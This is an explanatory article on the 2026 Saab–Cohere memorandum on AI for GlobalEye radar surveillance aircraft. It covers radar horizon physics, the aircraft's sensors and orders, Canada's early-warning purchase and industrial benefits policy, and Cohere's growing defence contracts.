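# The Cohere and Saab agreement on AI for GlobalEye surveillance aircraft

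## The aircraft and the two companies

On 23 March 2026 the Swedish defence company Saab and the Canadian AI company Cohere announced a memorandum of understanding (MOU) on AI for GlobalEye, the radar surveillance aircraft that Saab builds from a Canadian business jet. In an MOU, parties state that they intend to work together, usually without committing to buy or deliver anything. Saab tied this one directly to its campaign to sell GlobalEye to Canada, which was then looking for an aircraft of this kind.

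GlobalEye is an airborne early warning and control (AEW&C) aircraft. It carries a long-range radar and a crew who use the radar picture to warn and direct other forces. The crew distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones and guide fighters toward intruders. The fighters can then keep their own radars off, which makes them harder to find because an opponent can detect radar transmissions. The best-known AEW&C aircraft is the American Boeing E-3 Sentry, or AWACS, a four-engined jet with a rotating disc above its fuselage. The first AEW&C aircraft to enter production was developed during the Second World War. The US Navy ordered an airborne radar for it in February 1944, and by August engineers had flown a prototype on a modified torpedo bomber. The radar detected low-flying formations more than 160 km away.

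### Why the radar flies

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away beneath them, so a radar on the ground cannot detect a low-flying aircraft until it is quite close, no matter how powerful the transmitter is.

The distance follows from a right triangle. Draw a line from the Earth's centre to an antenna at height h, and another from the antenna to the point where its beam just grazes the surface. If R is the Earth's radius, the length of the grazing line is d = √((R + h)² − R²), and since h is tiny next to R this is very nearly √(2Rh). With R at 6,370 km, that comes to 3.57√h, for d in kilometres and h in metres. The atmosphere adds a little. Air thins with height, which bends radio waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is. The factor then rises from 3.57 to 4.12. A target above the surface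 has a horizon of its own, and the two distances add up, which gives the formula in OneSDR's *Radio Horizon Calculator*:

d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

A cruise missile flying at 100 m comes into the line of sight of an antenna at 10,000 m at a distance of 4.12 × (√10,000 + √100), or about 453 km. For an antenna on a 25 m mast, the distance is 4.12 × (√25 + √100), or about 62 km. At 900 km/h, the missile covers the longer distance in about half an hour and the shorter one in about four minutes. A circle with a radius of 453 km has an area of about 645,000 square kilometres, roughly 54 times that of the circle around the mast. In *Why long-range airborne surveillance matters*, a page for prospective customers, Saab bases the case for its aircraft on the same geometry.

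The formula gives an upper limit. Hills shorten the distance, a small object may return too weak an echo, and unusual weather can bend the waves more or less than normal. Because of the square root, each extra metre of altitude adds less distance than the one before. An antenna at 5,000 m has 71% of the horizon distance it would have at 10,000 m.

### GlobalEye

The Canadian manufacturer Bombardier makes the jet. The United Arab Emirates and Sweden chose the Global 6000 model, and newer orders use its successor, the Global 6500. Bombardier delivers a finished aircraft to Linköping, Sweden, where Saab strengthens the fuselage and wing, adds electrical power and cooling, and installs the sensors and consoles. According to Saab's *AEW&C for multi-domain superiority*, the converted aircraft operates above 35,000 feet (about 10,700 m) and can use runways as short as 6,500 feet (about 2 km).

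GlobalEye's main sensor is the Erieye ER ("extended range") radar, which sits in a long, narrow housing on top of the fuselage. Cavling (2026) writes in *Saabs flygande radar blir miljardmaskin* that from a distance the aircraft looks like an exclusive business jet with an unusually large ski box on its roof.

The E-3 rotates its antenna mechanically, so its radar scans each target about once every ten seconds. Erieye's antenna stays still and only the beam moves. The antenna is an active electronically scanned array (AESA), a panel of many small modules that each transmit and receive; the original Erieye has 192 of them. When the modules transmit in step, their waves reinforce one another at right angles to the panel and largely cancel in other directions, which produces a narrow beam. A computer steers the beam by making each module transmit slightly later than its neighbour, so that the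 waves reinforce one another in a slanted direction.

To steer a beam to an angle θ from straight ahead, neighbouring modules a distance s apart must differ in phase by 2πs sin θ / λ, where λ is the wavelength. Erieye transmits at around 3 GHz, a wavelength of about 10 cm. If the modules are 5 cm apart, a common spacing for such arrays, a beam 30 degrees off centre needs a phase difference of a quarter of a cycle between neighbours, which is a delay of about 83 trillionths of a second.

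Because the antenna doesn't have to rotate, the radar can return often to an object that interests the crew and spend less time on empty sky. Janes' *Saab receives GlobalEye order from undisclosed Middle East customer* (2026) gives the range as more than 650 km and says that focusing the radar's energy can extend it. The fixed panel works best over about 150 degrees on each side of the aircraft and less well in the narrow sectors ahead and behind.

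Saab says that the ER version detects stealthy aircraft at a range 70% greater than before, and Janes reports that gallium nitride, the semiconductor in the new modules, doubles the radar's power efficiency. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the transmitted power adds only about 19% to the range, while a 70% gain requires roughly an eightfold improvement in the radar as a whole. If both figures are right, most of the gain must come from other changes, perhaps spending longer on each target or better signal processing.

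The 650 km range has a similar limitation. Saab claims it for objects in the air, at sea and on the ground, but by the horizon formula, a radar at 10,700 m can reach that far in normal weather only if the target is at least about 3,000 m up. A ship that rises 30 m above the water drops below the radar's horizon at around 450 km. Saab's March 2026 flyer, *GlobalEye*, is more exact and gives the detection range for sea targets as "out to the elevated horizon".

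Erieye ER can detect an object and track its movement, but often can't identify it. The aircraft's other sensors help with identification. Janes lists a second radar, the Leonardo Seaspray 7500E, which has 360-degree coverage and specialises in the sea surface, and a turret with daylight and infrared cameras, the Star SAFIRE 380-HD. According to Saab's flyer, the two radars together can find objects as small as a periscope. The flyer also lists a mode that distinguishes moving vehicles from the ground around them.

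Several of the remaining devices mostly receive signals. An electronic support measures suite detects transmissions from other radars, which often reveal the type of ship or aircraft carrying them. AIS and ADS-B receivers collect the identity and position that ships and airliners broadcast. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded query, and friendly military aircraft reply automatically. None of these is conclusive alone. A ship's crew can switch off AIS or transmit a false position, and an aircraft that doesn't answer an IFF query may simply have a broken transponder.

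All of this feeds the mission system, which consists of the computers, software and operator consoles that turn sensor data into a usable picture. GlobalEye has five operator stations, but it can also fly with no operators aboard and send its data to a ground station. Cohere's software would join a mission system in which Saab already advertises "AI and machine learning" for identifying patterns and supporting commanders' decisions. Saab doesn't specify which models it uses or what data they process.

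Endurance matters because a radar aircraft protects an area only while it is overhead. GlobalEye's published endurance is more than 11 hours in the Government of Sweden's *NATO selects Saab GlobalEye airborne warning and control system* (2026), over 12 in Saab's flyer, and more than 13 in the company data that Janes cites. Some of the difference may come from the choice of jet and how each source defines endurance. Even at the highest figure, an air force needs several aircraft to keep one on station around the clock, because of transit and maintenance.

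By October 2026 Saab had firm orders for twelve aircraft and had delivered five. The table is based on Cavling's survey of the order book and Saab's announcements.

| Customer | Aircraft | Price | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | US$1.27 billion for the original 2015 order, with later additions of US$238 million and US$1.018 billion | All delivered, 2020–2024 |
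| Sweden | 3 | About SEK 9.9 billion | First aircraft in testing, delivery planned for 2027 |
| France | 2, with an option on 2 more | About SEK 12.3 billion | Ordered December 2025, deliveries planned for 2029–2032 |
| Undisclosed Middle Eastern country | 2 | SEK 10.1 billion | Ordered July 2026, deliveries planned for 2030 |

The prices are not directly comparable. The French contract, for example, covers ground equipment, training and support (Saab, 2025). Saab (2026) disclosed only the newest customer's region, the price and the delivery year. Sweden's first aircraft had not yet flown when Saab presented it in mid-October, according to CPM Defence Network's *Saab präsentiert erstes GlobalEye-Flugzeug für Schweden* (2026).

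NATO had opened negotiations on up to ten aircraft and Canada on six, and the Netherlands had signed a letter of intent for one, but none of the three had placed an order. Cavling reports that Saab's chief executive, Micael Johansson, wants to raise output from about two aircraft a year to six by around 2030. When the MOU appeared in March 2026, Saab had sold just ten GlobalEyes, and only the Emirates had any in service.

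### From echo to screen

When an aircraft is flying low over the sea 300 km from a GlobalEye, a short radar pulse takes two thousandths of a second to reach it and return as a faint echo. The radar calculates the aircraft's distance from this delay and its bearing from the direction of the beam. The pulse also hits the waves below, which return a far stronger echo called clutter.

The radar tells the two apart by movement. An object approaching the radar squeezes the returning waves together and raises their frequency, the same Doppler effect heard when a siren passes. At a wavelength of 10 cm, a closing speed of 250 metres a second shifts the echo by 5,000 hertz. The radar's processor corrects for GlobalEye's own speed and filters out whatever moves no faster than the sea. Pilots exploit this filter by flying at right angles to the beam. Their aircraft is then getting neither closer nor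 further away, so its echo looks much like clutter and may disappear for a time.

The processor then compares the remaining signal with a threshold. Setting the threshold too low fills the screens with false alarms from waves, birds and electronic noise, while setting it too high means small or distant objects go unnoticed. The processor records each echo above the threshold as a plot, a single time-stamped observation with a position, a speed toward or away from the radar and a signal strength.

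A single plot gives little information about where an aircraft is going. Tracking software predicts where each known object should be at the next look and checks whether a new plot falls near that point. If so, the software adds the plot to that object's record and corrects its estimate of course and speed. If a plot fits no known object, the software opens a tentative record and waits for further plots to confirm it. A confirmed record is called a track. The mission system keeps one for each detected object, with its position, course, speed and identity. Tracking can also introduce errors. The software may swap the tracks of two aircraft that cross paths, and when an echo fades, it continues the track on prediction alone, so for some seconds the screen shows only the aircraft's predicted position.

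The track's identity field is empty at first. The mission system looks for an IFF reply, an ADS-B broadcast or an intercepted radar signal from the same place, and merges what it finds into the track. If it finds nothing, the operator's map shows the aircraft as a symbol marked unknown, with a number, a heading and a speed. The operator can have the radar look at the aircraft more often, turn the camera toward it if it is close enough, check the track against known flight plans, or call a colleague on the ground. If the aircraft still seems suspicious, the operator reports it and may direct a fighter to intercept it. Data links send the track to ships, other aircraft and ground headquarters, which can act on it even if their own radars have detected nothing.

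Until a track is formed, the data consists of large numbers of measurements that specialised software must process within fractions of a second. Operating the aircraft also involves a good deal of language: radio calls, orders, intelligence reports, mission logs and, after landing, fault reports and maintenance manuals. This work is slower because people have to read and write most of the material.

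### Saab and Cohere

Saab began in 1937 as a maker of military aircraft and is best known abroad for the Gripen fighter. It also makes weapons, sensors, command and control systems and underwater systems, and employs 29,000 people according to Saab's *The Netherlands announces intention to procure GlobalEye* (2026). Ericsson, another Swedish company, began developing the Erieye radar in 1985 under a contract from Sweden's defence procurement agency and delivered the first two production sets in 1996. Saab bought Ericsson's military radar business in 2006. Earlier versions of the radar fly on Saab's own turboprops and on Brazilian Embraer jets, for customers that include Brazil, Greece and Pakistan. Saab so has long experience of fitting its radar to other manufacturers' aircraft and of getting equipment from many suppliers to work together in one cabin. Other firms make GlobalEye's cameras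 and maritime radar, and Cohere's software would be another outside component.

Cohere is a much younger company, founded in Toronto in 2019. It builds large language models, the kind of AI behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. These models are trained on large amounts of text to read and write language, and they can call other software. Cohere sells mainly to companies and governments, which use its models for tasks such as searching internal documents, summarising reports and drafting text. In the March announcement, the company described itself as "security-first" and listed headquarters in Toronto and San Francisco and offices in New York, London, Montreal, Paris and Seoul. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang expressed hope in the announcement that the collaboration would help teams process complex data faster and make critical decisions, but he cited no results from an aircraft.

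Cohere is a plausible partner for an arms manufacturer because it sells models for use on-premises, on computers the customer controls. Most people use language models through a cloud service, which sends their questions to a data centre that the developer owns or rents and returns the answers. Cohere offers that too, but an on-premises customer receives the model itself, a very large file of numbers produced by training, along with the software to run it. Questions and documents can then stay on the customer's own network. The customer has to buy and maintain the hardware, install each new version, and choose a model small enough for its machines.

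On-premises AI appeals to an air force, which could hardly send classified radar tracks to a commercial data centre and cannot count on a fast, unbroken connection to one from an aircraft on patrol. Saab accordingly refers to on-premises integration in its announcement, but does not say where the computers would be. A maintenance depot has room for a rack of servers, and its staff can wait a minute for an answer, whereas a computer in the cabin of a business jet has to share space, electrical power and cooling with the radar.

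## Canada's search for a radar aircraft, up to March 2026

Canada covers nearly ten million square kilometres and has never had its own AEW&C aircraft. It shares the defence of the continent's airspace with the United States through the North American Aerospace Defence Command (NORAD), which watches for bombers and missiles and sends fighters to meet unidentified aircraft. According to the defence news site Army Recognition, Canada relies on fixed radars and its allies' surveillance aircraft for early warning in the north.

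The fixed radars form a line across the Arctic that can detect a low-flying missile as it crosses but can't track it farther south. A station with a 25 m mast would have such a missile in view for about eight minutes at most, including both its approach and departure. Canada is also buying an over-the-horizon radar, which bounces its signals off the upper atmosphere. It can detect aircraft at very long range but usually can't locate them precisely enough to guide a fighter.

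The American E-3s that could fill the gap are old and dwindling in number. The type entered service in 1977 and is built on the airframe of the Boeing 707, an airliner long out of production. The US Air Force has retired about half of its E-3s since 2023. Chomsky reports in *Canada weighs Saab, Boeing and L3Harris early warning aircraft* that Canadian military officials worry most about Russia and China, including missiles launched from the north, the sea or space. Of these threats, a radar aircraft is most useful against those that fly low, especially cruise missiles.

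### The requirement

Ottawa announced the purchase in its defence policy of April 2024, and officials soon confirmed to Aviation Week (2024) that it would cost more than C$5 billion (about US$3.65 billion). National Defence's *Airborne Early Warning & Control*, an entry in the ministry's online list of planned purchases, gives the fullest public statement of the requirement. The ministry wants six aircraft, each with a radar that covers air and sea and can support fighter control, sensors that detect others' transmissions, and room for a full crew that can direct operations on its own.

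The budget figure is a range with no upper limit, and it covers upkeep and the buildings for a single main base as well as the aircraft. The base will probably have hangars, simulators, fuel storage and housing. Dividing C$5 billion by six therefore gives a poor estimate of the price of one aircraft.

Under its published timetable, National Defence planned to start defining the project in detail in fiscal year 2032/33, and to receive the first aircraft in 2037/38 and the last in 2040/41. These dates still stood in December 2025, according to *Saab GlobalEye Wins Canadian Selection For AEW&C* (Trimble, 2026).

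By then the Defence Investment Agency (DIA) was managing the purchase. Prime Minister Mark Carney's government had created the agency in October 2025 to lead large military purchases and speed them up. Traditionally, National Defence wrote the requirement, the procurement ministry ran the contract and the industry ministry negotiated the economic benefits. The DIA's *Projects and partnerships* lists the radar aircraft among its projects. The governing Liberals had also promised in their 2025 election platform to buy "Canadian-made" AEW&C aircraft, a phrase that favoured any bidder using a Bombardier jet.

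### Three contenders

Two of the three main contenders did.

| | GlobalEye | E-7 Wedgetail | Aeris X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main company | Saab, Sweden | Boeing, United States | L3Harris, United States |
| Airframe | Bombardier Global 6500 business jet | Boeing 737 airliner | Bombardier Global 6500 business jet |
| Radar | Erieye ER, in a fixed housing above the fuselage, strongest to the sides | Northrop Grumman MESA, in a fixed fin above the fuselage, 360 degrees | Israeli Elta radar in panels that follow the aircraft's skin, 360 degrees |
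| Where built | Jet in the Toronto area, conversion in Sweden, with an offer to move work to Canada | United States, with some integration work possible in Canada | Jet in the Toronto area, conversion in Mirabel, Quebec |
| Status in early 2026 | Ten sold, five of them in service with the Emirates | In service with Australia, South Korea and Turkey; conversions under way for Britain | Sold to South Korea; conversion work begun |

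The E-7 had the longest service record and the largest cabin. In June 2025, however, the Pentagon proposed cancelling the purchase by the US Air Force, the aircraft's biggest customer, but Congress kept the purchase going. Boeing also had the weakest claim to be offering a Canadian-made aircraft. Its spokesperson told CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, that companies had converted E-7s in four countries, which suggested that some of the work could be done in Canada.

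Aeris X was the newest of the three. South Korea chose it in October 2025 for a programme worth about US$2.26 billion, according to Shephard Media's *L3Harris begins work on South Korean AEW&C aircraft, eyes further international opportunities*. L3Harris says it beat GlobalEye and the E-7 there. Its radar and command system come from Israel Aerospace Industries and its subsidiary Elta. L3Harris (2026) describes the two systems together as already operational in Asia, Europe and the Middle East, although the Canadian bid would put them on a different jet.

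In a sales paper, L3Harris (2026) claims two advantages for its aircraft, all-round coverage and a cruising altitude of 41,000 feet (about 12,500 m). The coverage advantage is real, because GlobalEye's Erieye radar is weaker ahead of and behind the aircraft. The altitude matters less. In *Canada’s surprise plan to buy Saab command jets leaves competitors seeking answers* (Reevely, 2026), Jason Lambert, who heads L3Harris's surveillance division, puts the altitude gap between the two aircraft at more than 10,000 feet. Saab says GlobalEye flies above 35,000 feet, which would make the gap less than 6,000 feet. By the horizon formula, a radar at 41,000 feet has a line of sight to the sea surface out to about 461 km, 8% farther than the roughly 426 km at 35,000 feet.

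Canada suspended military export permits to Israel in 2024, and some experts told CBC that this could complicate the L3Harris bid, which uses an Israeli radar. The suspension applied to exports to Israel, not purchases from it, but Canada may have to send the radar to Israel for repair or joint development.

Saab was the only one of the three based outside the United States, and President Donald Trump's tariffs had made many Canadians wary of depending on American suppliers. Justin Massie, a political scientist at the Université du Québec à Montréal, saw the purchase as a choice between ever closer integration with the American military and stronger ties with Europe.

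### The industrial benefits policy

In Canada, a company that wins a defence contract above C$100 million must, with some exceptions, generate business in the country worth as much as the contract. The industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), runs the policy.

In a competition, each bidder submits an economic plan, called a Value Proposition, alongside its price and technical offer. ISED's guide for bidders, *Industrial and Technological Benefits Policy* (2022), sets out the rules. The plan may include work on the equipment as well as unrelated business, such as orders placed with a Canadian supplier in another industry. Bidders generally must name specific deals worth at least 30% of their price, and small and medium-sized firms have to be involved in 15% of the total obligation.

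ISED can score the plan on work for the Canadian defence industry, supplier development, research, exports and training. The result generally counts for at least 10% of the overall bid score, which can be enough to decide a contest between bidders who are close on price and performance. AI is one of ISED's "Key Industrial Capabilities", fields in which it especially wants suppliers to invest, and a bidder may earn extra points for commitments in them. However, National Defence lists these capabilities as "not applicable" in its entry for the radar aircraft.

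ISED's *Industrial and Technological Benefits (ITB)*, the model terms for contracts, gives a contractor credit only for the Canadian part of a purchase. If an Ontario supplier sells Saab a component for C$10 million before tax, and C$4 million of that pays for imported parts, Saab earns C$6 million in credit. But for some purchases, including work on the contract itself by a Canadian company outside the contractor's group, ISED credits the full price once the Canadian share reaches 70%.

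Other spending earns credit worth several times its value. Cash for research at a small Canadian firm can count for nine times its value, and cash for joint research with a university for five times. In February 2026 the government announced a further category for investments that build new industrial capacity, and it has since added this to the model terms. A contractor that put C$20 million in cash into research at a Canadian AI company could now claim C$100 million of credit, if ISED agreed that the money created new capacity in a priority field. On a C$5 billion contract, that would meet 2% of the obligation for 0.4% of the contract's value. ISED limits credit from this category to a quarter of the total.

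The contractor must also show that each deal brings new work to Canada and that the benefits policy, or the expectation of a contract under it, helped cause the deal. The second condition gives a company good reason to announce that a partnership is linked to a Canadian sale, as Saab did with Cohere. A company may "bank" approved deals before it has a contract and use them for up to half of a later obligation.

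ISED credits only written agreements with a stated dollar value, so an MOU without one would earn no credit by itself. It can lead to an agreement that does earn credit, such as a software licence or a paid trial.

Once a contract is signed, the supplier reports every year, and ISED checks its claims before granting credit. By default, the supplier has one year to identify deals worth 60% of the contract price and three years to identify the rest. If it misses a milestone, the government can hold back 10% of its payment claims until it makes up the difference or presents an acceptable plan. At the end, the government can demand 10% of any shortfall in the total, or 20% of a shortfall in the commitments made in the bid. A supplier that fell C$1 billion short on a C$5 billion contract would owe C$100 million at the 10% rate. The model terms cap all such remedies at a combined 10% of the contract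 price, so for some companies it may be cheaper to pay than to deliver.

How much Canada gains from this policy is unclear. The Auditor General of Canada's *Industrial and Technological Benefits* (2024) examined ISED's records of 60 purchases above C$100 million between 2014 and 2023. Eight carried no obligation, and two carried obligations below the full contract value. ISED could not show that the policy was meeting its objectives, and nobody had worked out its full cost, which includes delays to negotiations and contractors' expenses in managing their obligations.

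### A purchase without a scored competition

The scoring never applied to the radar aircraft, because the government held no competition. L3Harris had been preparing for one. "We expected a full competition," Lambert told Reevely in May 2026, after Carney had announced that Canada would negotiate with Saab alone. Industry Minister Mélanie Joly said that talks with Saab had begun at the Paris air show in June 2025 and continued privately for months. The talks had been going on for about nine months when Saab and Cohere signed their MOU.

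The obligation to match the contract's value also applies to purchases without competition, but for these ISED negotiates the benefits directly with the supplier. No published formula limits how much weight ministers give those benefits. Joly told Reevely that the domestic benefits of Saab's offer were a key part of the decision.

Saab's use of a Bombardier jet distinguished it from Boeing but not from L3Harris, which offered the same jet and a conversion line in Quebec. This helps explain why Saab would want an agreement with Cohere, which gave it a Canadian partner in AI, a field the government wanted to promote. Other arms companies had made the same calculation. Both bidders for Canada's new submarines had already teamed up with Cohere, according to *Saab signs deal with Canadian AI firm Cohere on Global Eye jets* (2026), a Canadian Press story published by rdnewsNOW.

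### Saab's campaign

Saab's main argument was that its existing partnership with Bombardier could grow. It promised that if Canada bought the aircraft, it would share intellectual property and know-how so that Canadians could build, maintain and upgrade it themselves. In November 2025 Saab added a training agreement with CAE, a Montreal company known for its flight simulators. CAE was not exclusive to Saab. L3Harris' *Airborne Early Warning & Control (AEW&C)* (2026), a two-page pitch from February, lists CAE as the training provider for Aeris X.

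Saab was also trying to sell Canada a fighter, the Gripen. Canada had chosen the American F-35 over it in an earlier competition and planned to buy 88, but had committed to only 16. In March 2025, after Trump began his trade war, the government opened a review of the order. In November, Joly complained that the F-35 contract brought too little work to Canadian firms (Quinn, *Canada Says F35 Contract Doesn't Provide Enough Jobs*). Swedish officials were visiting Ottawa that day.

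The following month Saab gave Ottawa proposals for both the Gripen and GlobalEye. It forecast 12,600 jobs if Canada built them at home (Reguly, 2025, *Building military aircraft in Canada would create more than 12,000 jobs*). Air Data News reported that 9,000 of those jobs would come from the fighter and 3,600 from the radar aircraft. CBC reported in January 2026 that the total depended on Canada ordering 72 Gripens and six GlobalEyes. A government that wanted only the radar aircraft could therefore expect less than a third of the jobs.

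Saab has published little about how it reached these numbers. During the earlier fighter competition, it promised in *The Made in Canada Fighter* that the Gripen would bring 6,000 jobs over 40 years. By late 2025 the figure was 10,000. Saab spokesperson Jenny Gerdes said in rdnewsNOW's *Critics question Saab’s offer to bring 10,000 aerospace jobs to Canada* (2025) that the estimate came from projected world demand for the Gripen and the production, upkeep and research Canada would do. Saab wouldn't release a breakdown while it was talking to the government. Because the estimate relies on world demand, many of the jobs would depend on orders from other countries. Saab's pitch included building Gripens for Ukraine, which had said it wanted the aircraft.

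Defence economists and F-35 supporters called the 10,000 figure "completely unrealistic", according to 19FortyFive's *F-35 vs JAS 39 Gripen*. They pointed to Brazil, where a Gripen assembly line employs only a few hundred people. The comparison is fair for assembly, but Saab's figure also included upkeep, research and export work. Nobody outside the talks could check how much each contributed without seeing Saab's model.

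L3Harris showed some of the calculation behind its jobs forecast. It expected Aeris X to bring 4,715 jobs, of which only 1,600 were direct. It estimated the rest, at suppliers and in the wider economy, by multiplying the direct jobs by 2.2. More than half of the total depended on export sales. The company's table mistakenly adds 450 direct and 990 indirect jobs in converting the aircraft to get 1,035 instead of 1,440, so the total should have been 5,120.

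Saab stood to gain if Canada cut its F-35 order, but L3Harris had an interest in the full purchase of 88 fighters. Its Mirabel division was Canada's chosen partner for an F-35 maintenance depot, and the company warned that buying fewer than 88 would greatly reduce the country's chances of servicing American F-35s there. Canada's fighter review was still undecided on 27 May 2026, when Carney brushed aside a question from reporters about whether buying GlobalEye could affect its outcome.

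## Cohere's move into defence work, 2025 to early 2026

Saab was at least the fourth foreign defence company to sign with Cohere in under four months. The first was Thales of France, which signed a contract in December 2025 to use Cohere's software in maintaining Canadian navy ships. The German submarine builder TKMS and South Korea's Hanwha followed in January. Cohere had become known for selling to businesses such as the Royal Bank of Canada. Its on-premises models, which suited a bank's confidential records, could also serve armed forces.

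### First customers in national security

Cohere was selling to a Canadian intelligence agency before any of these deals. *Cohere had contract with Canadian cyber intelligence agency, documents reveal* (Hemmadi, 2025) describes an October 2024 memo that officials prepared for then prime minister Justin Trudeau. According to the memo, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's cyber intelligence agency, had a contract for Cohere's technology, which could run on a client's premises and on systems physically cut off from outside networks (air-gapped). The unredacted parts don't include the price or the agency's purpose for the models, and CSE declined to comment.

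In February 2025 Cohere hired Dave Ferris to head its sales to governments. Ferris had spent nearly 17 years in the Canadian Armed Forces, including several at the Pentagon. The following month he described to a US Senate subcommittee what AI could do for the military (*Written Testimony of Dave Ferris*, 2025). In most of his examples, there was more material than the analysts could handle. Language models could translate and summarise intercepted messages and pick out the few that a person should read, and other kinds of AI could search network records for signs of an intrusion. He said that people and AI working together "consistently" did better than either alone, but cited no trial.

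Ferris also argued that the military should prefer small models, which can run on limited hardware in the field or on a classified server. Cohere's newest model at the time, Command A, needed two GPUs (specialised chips), and he said larger models needed 32 or more.

### Federal support

Five days before Ferris testified, the Government of Canada (2025) finalised an investment of up to C$240 million in Cohere's C$725 million computing project. The government wanted Canada to have more of the GPUs that developers need in large numbers to train and run language models. The money came from a C$2 billion national computing strategy, and Cohere was the first company to receive any under the part meant for AI data centres. The stated aim was commercial. The strategy also included a smaller, secure system for research that could serve national security, but two public bodies were to lead it.

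Cohere uses the grant to buy capacity in a new data centre that the American company CoreWeave is building in Canada. Geoff Gordon, who runs a rival computing firm in Calgary, called it "ridiculous" that federal money would flow to a US company. Sobowale (2025) points out in *Cohere Is Canada’s Biggest AI Hope. Why Is It So American?* that the government hadn't required a Canadian supplier and that the Canadian alternatives lacked CoreWeave's access to the most sought-after chips.

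In June 2025 Cohere signed memoranda of understanding with the Canadian and British governments. The Canadian one covered the use of AI in government and joint research with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studies the risks of AI. The research was to focus on practical risks and better safeguards for models. Cohere also agreed to develop its plans for data centres in Canada. BetaKit asked Cohere and the prime minister's office whether any money came with the agreement, but had no answer by the time it published *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*.

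The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) was more explicit about military work, listing defence and national security among the fields where AI could improve services. The British technology ministry said Cohere's defence role might include helping to develop policy positions.

Canada signed a second MOU on 19 August 2025. In it, Canada and Cohere undertake to "explore opportunities" to use AI across the public service and to build up Canada's ability to export it (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). The agreement is non-binding, and a government spokesperson, Sofia Ouslis, told BetaKit that it had not yet led to any contracts (*Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*). The industry ministry, ISED, was already testing a Cohere model in a tool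 that transcribes and summarises parliamentary committee meetings.

Only the March 2025 agreement came with a published sum. The MOUs still had some value to Cohere as advertising. Ouslis said that a Canadian product gains credibility abroad when the government considers it for public use. In June, Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, had made a similar argument about defence spending, saying that a government contract would help young Canadian firms attract investors from around the world.

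### Both submarine bidders

Canada has four submarines, only one of which is seaworthy, and plans to buy up to twelve new ones. In August 2025 the government narrowed the choice of supplier to TKMS and Hanwha Ocean.

Cohere signed with TKMS first, on 13 January 2026. TKMS (2026) announced that the two companies would study how language models and other AI could support decisions on board, manage the submarine's information and help with training. The planned work consisted of research, prototypes and evaluation. Ferris, speaking for Cohere, said the technology would reduce the mental load on sailors.

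The Hanwha agreement followed on 26 January, at a trade forum in Toronto. According to Naval Today's *Hanwha inks MoUs with Canadian companies on Canadian Patrol Submarine Project* (2026), Cohere would develop models with Hanwha Ocean and its sister company Hanwha Systems for submarine operations and for the shipyard. Some would be multimodal, able to handle images or other data as well as text. The Korea Times' *Hanwha signs 5 MOUs with Canadian firms to boost submarine project odds* (2026) describes only the shipyard work, a model for planning, designing and manufacturing submarines.

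Hanwha signed five MOUs that day, some firmer than others. The one with Algoma Steel was binding and worth up to US$250 million. The companies announced no value for Cohere's, and ISED requires a stated value before it grants credit.

The government wanted a single supplier. BetaKit's *Cohere teams up with Swedish defence firm Saab on AI* notes that by joining both bids, Cohere could have a role whichever company won. Cohere risked little by doing this, since its commitments were mostly exploratory. The bidders probably gained less, because naming the same Canadian AI partner gave neither an advantage over the other, although a bidder without Cohere might have looked weaker.

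On 6 July 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney named TKMS the preferred supplier, with which Canada would negotiate, and kept Hanwha in reserve in case the talks failed. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney announces the preferred supplier* (2026), Carney called the decision difficult and close, and said that TKMS would have to match the full value of the contract with investment in Canada, which he put at tens of billions of dollars. The parties intend to conclude the contract by the end of 2027, according to Kongsberg's *Canada selects 212CD submarines*. BNN Bloomberg's *TKMS floats working with European shipyards to deliver Canada's subs faster* (2026) reported that in August the head of TKMS was still proposing ways to deliver the boats sooner.

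On 29 June, a week before Carney's announcement, TKMS said it had signed an "eight-figure" contract with Cohere, but didn't name the currency. The contract covers North, Cohere's platform for agentic AI, in which a model carries out a task in several steps by using other software. Cohere is to connect North to TKMS's business systems so that employees can find information and automate routine work.

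The contract is for "internal business purposes" at TKMS, so sailors will not use the result at sea, although the announcement discusses submarines at length and Ferris again mentions the load on sailors. A broader framework agreement allows for research and products later, and TKMS says the work may count toward its Canadian obligations. Even at the top of the eight-figure range, the contract would amount to about 1% of the investment that Carney described.

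Hanwha and Cohere followed their first MOU with a trial project, agreed at the end of March, according to the Canadian defence magazine Vanguard. In the trial, AI helps write and check the specification documents that guide a ship's design and purchasing. A shipyard needs these documents for every vessel, so Hanwha could use the results even without a Canadian order.

### The Palantir reports

Palantir is an American company that sells data analysis software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and immigration authorities. In December 2024 the technology site TechCrunch reported that Cohere was working with Palantir to deploy its models. TechCrunch based this on a video that Palantir had posted, in which a Cohere engineer reportedly discussed using the models with a Palantir customer.

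In June 2025 Hemmadi mentioned reports that Palantir had made Cohere's models available to its customers. In November Sobowale described a 2024 conference talk in which a Cohere representative explained how the company built custom models for Palantir's clients, without naming the clients. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst had told The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that he wasn't familiar with Palantir's work.

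Social media posts revived the matter in late May 2026, and Cohere then denied any relationship with Palantir. *Cohere says it is not working with Palantir* (McLauchlan, 2026) quotes Cohere's spokesperson, Kyle Lastovica, as saying that Palantir "is not a customer or partner". He said a prospective customer had asked for a short pilot project, which began in 2024, ended soon after and earned no revenue.

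Lastovica's account could explain the video, since an engineer might well have discussed a pilot while it was running. It fits less well with the talk Sobowale described, which seemed to concern an established service for several clients. Palantir has taken the video down and Cohere hasn't named the customer, so outsiders can't easily settle the question. The denial came at a sensitive time for the Canadian government, because the Investigative Journalism Foundation had just revealed that National Defence had paid Palantir C$46.8 million for software.

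### What Cohere allows

Cohere's leaders have been open about wanting military customers. Ivan Zhang, another co-founder, sat in the front row when Carney announced new defence money in June 2025, and said AI should be "a key piece" of Canada's defence strategy. Zhang later began hiring a team in Toronto to build AI agents for cybersecurity. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Cohere signs deal with Thales to use its AI* that technical staff on Cohere's public sector team must be Canadian citizens, ideally with top-secret clearance. In a September 2026 essay for Cohere, chief executive Aidan Gomez wrote that the company's systems run inside defence ministries, where a failure could affect national security. Frosst says any industry may use the technology if it follows Cohere's terms.

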